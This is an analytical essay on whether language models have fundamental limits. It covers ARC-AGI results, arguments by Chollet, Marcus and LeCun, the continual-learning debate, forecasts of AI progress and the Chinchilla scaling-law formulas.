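A model could still score highly on ARC by using stored material if its developers had trained it on enough similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect that this happened with the first two versions. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched ARC's numbers to their colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on millions of the results, which is the kind of practice Chollet had wanted to rule out.

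The ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to explain this way. The designers deliberately made the private games unlike the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. But a company could still generate large numbers of similar games, and outsiders cannot check what OpenAI or Anthropic used for training.

Beger and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for the sceptics. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, the models also had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new input-output pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three strongest models on the ordinary test solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but no model passed all five additional tests on more than 58%. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made,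 the models passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver that passes each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. Inconsistency from one attempt to the next explains more of the drop. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of cases when it took each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when it took a single kind of test five times. Most of these failures would therefore have appeared even if the type of question had stayed the same.

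Beger and colleagues also found that models gave answers that contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. However, each test took place in a separate conversation, so the models could not see those programs, and a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program. Their results on the new puzzles are harder to dismiss, because even the best model wrote a correct program for only a quarter of them. But the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and nobody measured how often people would pass all five tests.

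Other experiments count against the claim that neural networks can only recombine what they have stored. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, so it has no earlier examples to draw on. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but only 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its design builds in some of the puzzles' symmetries, much as the convolutional network's design helped it copy odd numbers.

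In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had spent several weeks on (quoted in Willison 2026). That same month, the model scored 0.5% on games that ordinary people could win. A model that could only retrieve solutions should have failed at both. It seems more likely that language models can handle new problems in fields they know a lot about, but do much worse in unfamiliar ones. Chollet and colleagues likewise argue that current AI's reasoning, unlike people's, depends on how well its training covers the subject.

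### Chollet on o3

Chollet responded to o3's success by arguing that o3 was a different kind of system. In his analysis for ARC Prize, he described ordinary language models as stores of millions of small programs. The model uses the prompt to fetch one and then runs it, a process he called "memorize, fetch, apply". A new task requires combining stored pieces into a new program. Chollet thought that o3 did this by searching through possible chains of thought, perhaps with another model to judge them, but he acknowledged that this was speculation. He concluded that o3 "proves that architecture is everything" and that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to the same scores.

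He was probably right about GPT-4. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest "base" language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "base" for general-purpose models that answer in a single attempt without extended reasoning, including models trained further after pretraining.

But "architecture" is a misleading word for the difference. OpenAI has not published o3's design, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has the same network as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet co-wrote, researchers first applied the technique behind the change to GPT-3 through an external harness, and OpenAI later developed the idea internally and built it into the model itself with o1, o3's predecessor.

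### What Marcus counts as neurosymbolic

Marcus instead attributes the progress to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with rule-based software and which he has recommended for decades. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is neurosymbolic and "NOT a pure LLM". He points to leaked source code containing a 3,167-line component that is largely if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He adds that a language model relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work whenever it runs a program, and he calls all this a "massive vindication".

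Critics answer that Marcus has quietly weakened his claim. They say he used to call language models the wrong approach, and now says only that they need tools.

Marcus's published statements partly clear him. *The Next Decade in AI* already called for hybrid systems in 2020, naming Google Search and the Go program AlphaGo as examples. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus describes his target as the belief that larger models and more data would be enough on their own. He also said in a July 2026 post on X that he does not see the companies' use of harnesses and symbolic tools as a failure.

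The larger problem is that Marcus's definition of "neurosymbolic" now covers almost everything. Ordinary code picks each token a language model writes, so if any rule-based software makes a system neurosymbolic, GPT-2 was neurosymbolic too. The word is more useful if it applies only when the symbolic part does something the network cannot do reliably by itself. One can test this by comparing the system with and without that part. Marcus makes this comparison for AlphaGo, which plays worse without its search program, but not for the if-then rules in Claude Code.

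Where such comparisons exist, the results are mixed. Lee's swap problems support Marcus, because GPT-6 Sol solved nearly all of them when it ran a program and almost none when it reasoned in text. On ARC-AGI-3, the official rules for comparing models provide no tools, although ARC Prize cannot rule out that a company's model uses hidden tools of its own. Yet ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down how unfamiliar games worked as logical rules, in a shorthand it had developed itself. That looks like symbol manipulation, but the network produced it as text. Marcus's 2020 paper allows for neural networks that manipulate symbols themselves, so this result fits his view that AI needs symbols, but it doesn't support the idea that engineers have to add them as a separate component.

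### Which feature the new systems kept

Whether the new systems kept the criticised feature, as the persistence premise requires, depends on what one calls the architecture:

| The criticised feature | Do the highest-scoring systems still have it? | Evidence of a limit on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer network | Probably, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full designs | None |
| Answering without extended reasoning | No | Poor scores on ARC-AGI-1, at least until March 2026 |
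| Working without tools such as a code interpreter | On ARC-AGI-3, as far as ARC Prize can tell | None below 79% |

If Chollet is right that o3 was a new kind of system, his account of ordinary language models stands, but the companies stopped relying on such models alone. If o3 was still a language model, his account of what language models cannot do was wrong. In either case, a forecaster could not have used his account to predict when OpenAI's systems would pass the test.

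Marcus faces a similar choice. If Claude Code is the hybrid he recommended, Anthropic has removed the feature he criticised, and his old objection is no reason to expect its future systems to stall. If Claude Code is still essentially a language model, the objection applies to it, but its success is evidence against him. Marcus also argues that hybrids are only a first step, but he needs separate evidence for that, because we can infer little about how far hybrids can go from the failures of pure language models.

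People who expected scaling alone to be enough were not proved right either. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, years of larger models and more data raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 by only five percentage points. Anyone who now cites o3 or Claude Code as proof that language models were sufficient all along is using "language model" for what people in 2020 would have called a language model with additions.

### Forecasting a component or a whole system

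"A language model that answers without extended reasoning will do poorly on ARC" is a forecast about a component. It was correct for more than five years, and it helps researchers decide what to build next. But someone who used it in 2024 to predict what AI companies would sell in 2026 would have been badly wrong. Most policy and planning decisions depend on forecasts about products. If software can do an accountant's work or find security flaws, the consequences for employers and regulators are the same whether the network or an attached program does the difficult part.

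The component still matters when the additions work for only one task. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Additions can also be expensive. Chollet and colleagues describe a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. If every new field needs its own harness, AI will spread more slowly than the best scores suggest.

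The adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3 is more general, because it gives the model a better memory and no advice about the games. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the run from $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI and ARC Prize had earlier disagreed over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the software around a model as well. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires the same setup for everyone, as The Decoder reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* took ARC Prize's side when OpenAI promoted the 99.9%. The standard score is better for comparing models, but the adapted score is closer to what a customer can do with a product that includes the extra memory.

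In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues predicted that whole AI systems could reliably automate a task if their training covered the necessary knowledge and something could check the results. They also dismissed as science fiction machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations. Ten months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Whether or not the proof refutes the remark about science fiction, it met both conditions, because the field has a vast literature and a program that can check every step. These conditions are more useful to a planner than a theory of how language models store programs, because they imply that progress will probably be slower in work that has little written knowledge or no quick way to tell whether a result is right.

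## Learning from text alone, with weights that stay fixed

Critics make two more arguments that language models lack something essential. The first is that text cannot teach a model how the physical world works, and the second is that a model can never properly learn a job if its weights stay fixed after training. Many of these critics conclude that human-level AI requires a new design, and some add that it must therefore be far away.

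### An octopus, a bear and a moving table

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the first argument with a thought experiment. Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts B off and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well because B's old replies are a good guide to what to say.

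*To Dissect an Octopus* describes two messages that are supposed to show that the octopus doesn't understand language. In one, A has built a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks what B thinks. In the other, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and asks for advice. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what coconuts or bears are. They think meaning connects words to something outside language, and that a system given only words cannot learn the connection.

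They asked GPT-2 the bear question and got useless replies. Later in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen tried it on GPT-3 and got several sensible ones. Today's chatbots answer both questions at length. The bear question has no single right answer, since the usual advice in North America is to fight back against a black bear and play dead with a grizzly.

But the octopus had heard only two people chatting, while a language model's training text includes bear safety leaflets and instructions for building catapults, so the models may have passed because somebody had already written down something close to the answer. Bender and Koller could also say that good advice does not prove understanding. But if the octopus can give good advice without understanding, A will never notice the difference, and the argument no longer gives a forecaster any prediction to check.

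In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun pointed out that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) notes that GPT-4 reasoned about such things with ease a year later. Most of GPT-4's training data was older than the interview, so the model probably did not learn the answer from the discussion that followed.

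GPT-4 could also process images, so it is an imperfect test of learning from text alone. But models trained only on text were also improving at common sense. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) repeated 80 questions from a test of GPT-3 two years earlier. The newer version of GPT-3 gave bizarre answers much less often, and its mistakes were subtler.

LeCun was probably right that few people bother to write down that objects move with tables, but he was wrong to treat this as an obstacle to learning it from text. People write about cups on trays, luggage on trains and plates that slide off when a ship rolls. A model that learns the pattern behind these descriptions will predict them better, so training can teach it the rule even if nobody states it.

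### How much a child sees

LeCun also made a more general argument about data in a 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, he put a model's training text at about 30 trillion words and a small child's visual input over four years at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is roughly the same amount of data. Yet children learn intuitive physics in a few months, he argued, while no robot could clear a dinner table.

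A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in four years, or 57.6 million seconds. The article says the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, but over that time this rate gives ten times as much data, about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Thirty trillion words or tokens, at four to six bytes each, make 1.2 to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

| Assumed rate | Visual data in four years | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
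| 2 MB per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | Roughly equal |
| 20 MB per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | Six to ten times as much |

LeCun has used both rates at different times. The lower one assumes two million nerve fibres that each carry about one byte per second.

Neither ratio is a good measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees stays the same from one second to the next. LeCun answers that this redundancy is useful, since a system can only learn structure from redundant data. But children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn that objects fall when dropped.

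People learn from far fewer words than language models do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion, or 225,000 times as many. This gap suggests that models learn inefficiently even from text. Text may be the wrong kind of data, as LeCun's comparison suggests, but the inefficiency would remain a problem if developers gave models video instead.

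*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains why LeCun thinks video needs a different design. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do the same for the next frame of a video, since even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts its input into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, then predicts the next description. Similarly, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

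The number of possible frames is not enough to support the argument. A passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Developers have tried the same with video by cutting frames into small squares. LeCun says this works poorly because so much of the next frame depends on details that the earlier ones do not contain. That is a reason to think such training is wasteful, but it doesn't show that it cannot work. The news site Transformer reports early successes for both approaches. A robot running a version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen, while other world models produce photorealistic images and help train self-driving cars.

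### World models inside small networks

In the debate, Brown compared language models to evolution, in which a simple objective produced complex organisms. He said models could solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. If so, a model trained to predict text might develop an internal model of what the text describes.

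Small networks are a good place to test this, because researchers know everything the network was trained on. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was given no rules and no picture of the board, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. They then trained a second small network to read the board position from the transformer's internal vectors, and it got about 98% of the squares right. When they changed those vectors to represent a different position, the transformer predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it had built a model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

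Larger models that have read only text provide related evidence. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Jack Merullo and colleagues connected an image network to a language model through a single layer and trained only that layer. The language model could then describe pictures, so its representations of things it had only read about must have had a lot in common with the image network's representations of how they look.

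A network can predict well with a poor model of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a transformer on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. In 2025, Vafa and others trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted them accurately, but when the researchers tested what it had learned about the forces, the result was nothing like Newton's law of gravity.

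These experiments refute the claim that predicting sequences cannot produce a world model. They also support LeCun's worry that such a world model may be patchy, and that nobody will notice until conditions change.

### Driverless cars and easy questions

When Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do (NDTV, 2026).

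A level-5 car could drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could handle. LeCun is right that no such car exists. Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in the United States, operates only in certain areas, but its cars already carry customers there. Transformer reports that they have driven more than 200 million miles.

The cars still make mistakes that seem strange after so much practice. Transformer notes that a Waymo might drive in circles for no apparent reason, which few teenagers with a licence would do.

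Driving is also a strange example for an argument about text, because Waymo's system learned from cameras, other sensors and simulated roads, which gave it plenty of the data that LeCun says language models lack. If it still needs far more practice than a person does, the problem is more likely to be how machines learn than what they learn from. One user quoted by NDTV objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That explains some of the gap, but Waymo's driverless miles alone amount to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving.

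Robots will soon provide another test. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, so he is not an extreme optimist.

LeCun and Manyika also discuss failures on simple questions. LeCun says that training will never cover every question, so a model that seemed brilliant can get something basic wrong. One user quoted by NDTV compared LeCun's reply about cars to mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for failing to count the Rs in "strawberry". Reasoning models can avoid that mistake by spelling the word out, so failures on easy questions are not always permanent.

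Models have improved more slowly at operating a computer, for example to order something from an online shop, than at coding or mathematics. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that this is because models see much less high-quality visual material than text during pretraining, and because a real shop would block a developer that sent a thousand agents to practise on its website. The slower progress therefore may not support LeCun's view that the method of prediction is at fault.

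### A new employee who never gets past the first day

The second argument is that a language model's weights stay fixed after training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the model's life cycle as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A user who corrects the model's mistake does not change its weights.

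Developers could keep adjusting the weights, but new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this "catastrophic forgetting" as an unsolved problem that researchers first observed more than 35 years ago. People avoid it partly because the hippocampus stores new memories separately before the rest of the brain slowly absorbs them. Freezing the weights also prevents users from teaching the model to be racist and keeps the company's safety tests valid.

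Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they pick up context and learn from their mistakes. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and giving notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has also never played. He argued that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as people do by 2032.

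Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, goes further. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate what people say, but should learn from the results of their own actions. He expects a system that learns continually from its own experience to make separate training stages unnecessary and language models obsolete. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that continual learning is missing. He said that the "age of scaling" lasted from 2020 to 2025, and that AI had returned to an age of research, "just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer.

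### Could a model learn linear algebra from a textbook?

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that frozen weights are a fundamental limit. He imagines a model observing a program as it learns to play the video game Breakout by changing its own weights over a million steps. To imitate the program, the frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations, with only a fixed number of layers.

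Byrnes accepts that chain of thought could in theory let a model with fixed weights simulate any computer, but doubts that the model would understand what it was doing. To test this, he proposes training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. The model would have to answer hard questions that the books do not answer directly.

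Byrnes predicts that it could not. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A student's brain changes as she works through the book, so she can understand the later chapters when she reaches them. The model's weights stay the same for every token it writes. The model can take notes, but Byrnes argues that they use the same unfamiliar concepts as the book, and it has to make sense of them within a single forward pass.

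One commenter on the post replied that notes do more than that. They carry the result of the model's last layers back to its first, so each forward pass can start from a finished explanation. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations it can absorb quickly and for noticing when it is still confused. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test but thought continued scaling might be enough.

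Written notes are enough for the five-cups problem because the latest order of the cups contains everything the next step requires. The disagreement is over whether notes are also enough for learning a concept. They can replace learning if a model can reduce "eigenvector" to a few sentences it can use immediately, but not if understanding requires thousands of small adjustments. No theorem settles this, so Byrnes's claim is a conjecture about what models can learn in practice, and nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

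Byrnes points out, as indirect evidence, that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data and that models do worse on unusual private software than on common tasks. As counterevidence, GPT-6.2 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with its weights frozen, but these games require only simple concepts, so they are much easier than Byrnes's test. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder for him to explain, because it must build on a great many intermediate results that were in no textbook. The proof may, however, only combine existing concepts.

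Byrnes's argument covers only models that learn by imitation and then stay frozen. He also believes that language models cannot invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but he does not argue for this in the post. He answered "Time will tell!" when a commenter asked why not.

### Long contexts, notes and frequent retraining

Other people doubt that a model needs to change its weights to learn on the job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an alternative. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that it will always see, plus detailed documentation that it can look up. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, it can work for 50 days before it runs out of room. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, it can work for 500 days. By then the company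 will have released a better model, which inherits the notes and shortens them.

Models have not been very good at taking such notes, but developers can train them to improve without changing the architecture. One model attempts a task and writes notes, a fresh copy uses the notes on similar and different tasks, and the training rewards notes that raise the combined score.

Frequent retraining adds a slower kind of learning, in which each new version can learn from its predecessors' mistakes. The product improves even though no single model does. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested treating the series of models as the learner. But a company's private knowledge reaches the next version only if the company lets the developer train on it, and the next version may be months away, while a new employee has to learn from mistakes sooner than that.

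In June 2026, Patel fairly summarised this case but was not convinced by it. The argument is that if employees become productive after six months, six months of work might fit into a model's context. Patel objected that a record that only grows would become unmanageable across many users. People compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them generalise. He also noted that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and the models learn almost nothing from that work.

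Lee's experiments support Patel's doubts about notes. GPT-6.1 Terra answered questions about long conversations better when it used the conversations themselves than when it used a separate record. A summary can leave out details that someone asks about later.

Researchers are also trying to solve the problem directly. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. Models built this way beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but the largest had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". Sholto Douglas of Anthropic was more hopeful about the field, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

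This disagreement may not matter for many purposes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Most jobs probably need some learning, but a developer can choose to automate the parts that need the least.

### Why Patel shortened his forecast

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected "actual AGI" within a decade or two. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

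Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel accepts that the progress has been mostly in proofs, and that there is little evidence of models producing deep new questions. But he thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mainly want to know which changes improve a model, and they can measure that.

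He also cited signs that AI was already speeding up the work. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still treats continual learning as important, and says that language models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. In his example, GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not edit his videos. He has, however, changed his estimate of how long the gap will last. If AI automates AI research, he expects one year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects that progress to produce systems with the missing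 abilities.

The argument is weakest on whether the missing abilities are easy to measure. One critic objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into metrics that a model cannot game. Patel replied that good metrics exist, such as how quickly a model masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could discover general relativity. The second is close to Byrnes's linear algebra test. Metrics like these give automated researchers a target to work on, though they don't guarantee that anyone can reach it.

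Patel's own argument from June is a harder problem for him. He wrote that reinforcement learning works best where a model can repeat a task thousands of times in identical conditions. A model can do this with software, but nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company. Automated researchers would have to invent a method that learns from a few such experiences. Yet Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. Past progress is therefore weaker evidence that research will soon produce a new way of learning, though it suggests that models can improve a great deal without one.

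### From "a new paradigm is needed" to "it is far off"

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models will never reach human-level AI, then asks how long the next breakthrough should take. With no better information, he uses Lindy's Law, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains as the assumption that a process will last about as long again as it already has.

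In the version that Alexander's numbers imply, if t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance that the next one comes within x years is

P = x / (t + x)

The chance is 50% when x equals t, and 25% when x is a third of t. The first and last rows below apply the same rule to other breakthroughs on Alexander's list.

| Last breakthrough of the necessary size | Years ago | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
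|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on how big a breakthrough one thinks is necessary, and people who call for a "new paradigm" rarely say how big a change they mean. LeCun wants to keep deep learning but replace the language model, which puts him in the second row. Someone who thinks neural networks themselves are a mistake belongs in the last row.

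The formula is also optimistic in one respect, because it estimates when another advance as important as the transformer will come, but not whether that advance will provide the missing ability. A breakthrough in generating video would count even if models still couldn't learn on the job. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and may soon have automated ones. Easy discoveries may also run out, but he argues that in most fields growth in the number of researchers has roughly offset this.

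He adds that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while the current one keeps improving, and that if it stalled, they would try the many ideas they already have and progress would resume. The arrival of reasoning models fits this account fairly well, since they solved ARC puzzles on which making ordinary models larger had hardly helped. But one success doesn't show that companies will always have an idea that works.

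One reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, said that forecasters should explain why their predictions differ from the many confident forecasts about technology that failed. Another argued that a first version of continual learning might be useless. If a system learned 100 times more slowly than a person, someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times. This is a good reason to expect a delay between discovering continual learning and seeing its effects. Alexander thinks the delay will be short because the computing power already exists.

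People who agree that something is missing still give very different estimates of how far off it is. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, thought continual learning was "three or four or five" major papers away.

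## Scaling laws and what a lower prediction error buys

People who expect AI to keep improving without a new paradigm usually cite scaling laws, the simple formulas that describe how language models get better at predicting text as developers make them larger and train them on more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from October, describes the prediction error as falling smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and model size increase. Optimists see no reason for this trend to stop now, whatever one thinks of the transformer's design.

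### A formula for prediction error

The error on this curve is called the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(p) over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token.

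Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The researchers interpret it as the unpredictability of text itself, since nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

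The team then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The table gives the formula's predicted loss for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. Training takes roughly 6·N·D operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation.

| Model | 2022 constants | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
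| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 | 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81 | 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032 ≈ 1.89 |
| Unlimited size and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The corrected fit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts. It found that the original paper had rounded b too much and that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The uncorrected constants imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla.

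With the 2022 constants, the larger model reaches a loss slightly below the minimum that the corrected fit allows for any model. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is a reason not to rely much on the exact value of E.

The meaning of E is also uncertain. If transformers could not learn some pattern in text at any size, their loss would level off above the true unpredictability of text, and the fitted E would include the difference. The curve could be smooth despite this permanent limit. The floor in Majumdar's scaling law depends only on the tasks, but the law's statistical assumptions may not hold for real transformers, so it does not rule out such a limit.

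### A regular curve with steep costs

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic. The believer points out that the loss has followed the curve through millionfold increases in computation. OpenAI also said that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The believer admits that there is no airtight theory of why scaling works, but notes that people used steam engines for a century before they fully understood thermodynamics.

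Extrapolating from a smooth curve can still give the wrong answer. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then trained very large models on fairly little data, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had mostly used much smaller models and had not matched the training schedule to the amount of data. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher but a quarter of the weights, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

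Sceptics are more interested in how much computation each improvement takes. In the example above, a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 6%. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord calculates from the 2020 results that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation, because the loss falls with the 20th root of computation and 2²⁰ is roughly a million. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the model before. Ord remarks that people would normally take such rapid growth in the computation required as evidence that an approach was going badly.

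Ord repeated the millionfold figure on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but the figure depends on what counts as error. If 1.69 of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, no model can remove that part, so a loss of 1.94 can never fall by half. The removable part is about 0.25. A hundredfold increase in computation halves it, and another hundredfold increase would halve it again.

*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) derives a similar rate for a simplified model of training. Once data becomes the main constraint, the removable error falls in inverse proportion to the seventh root of computation, so halving the error takes 128 times as much computation. Few companies could afford many such halvings, but each takes thousands of times less computation than Ord's figure suggests.

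Ord does not deny that progress has been fast. He describes the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling" and accepts that a small gain in accuracy could be worth a lot of money.

### From loss to abilities

A model's loss is a poor guide to the abilities customers pay for. With the 2022 constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla. That tiny difference accompanied a gain of more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. By contrast, years of scaling up ordinary models barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, until o3's different training raised them sharply.

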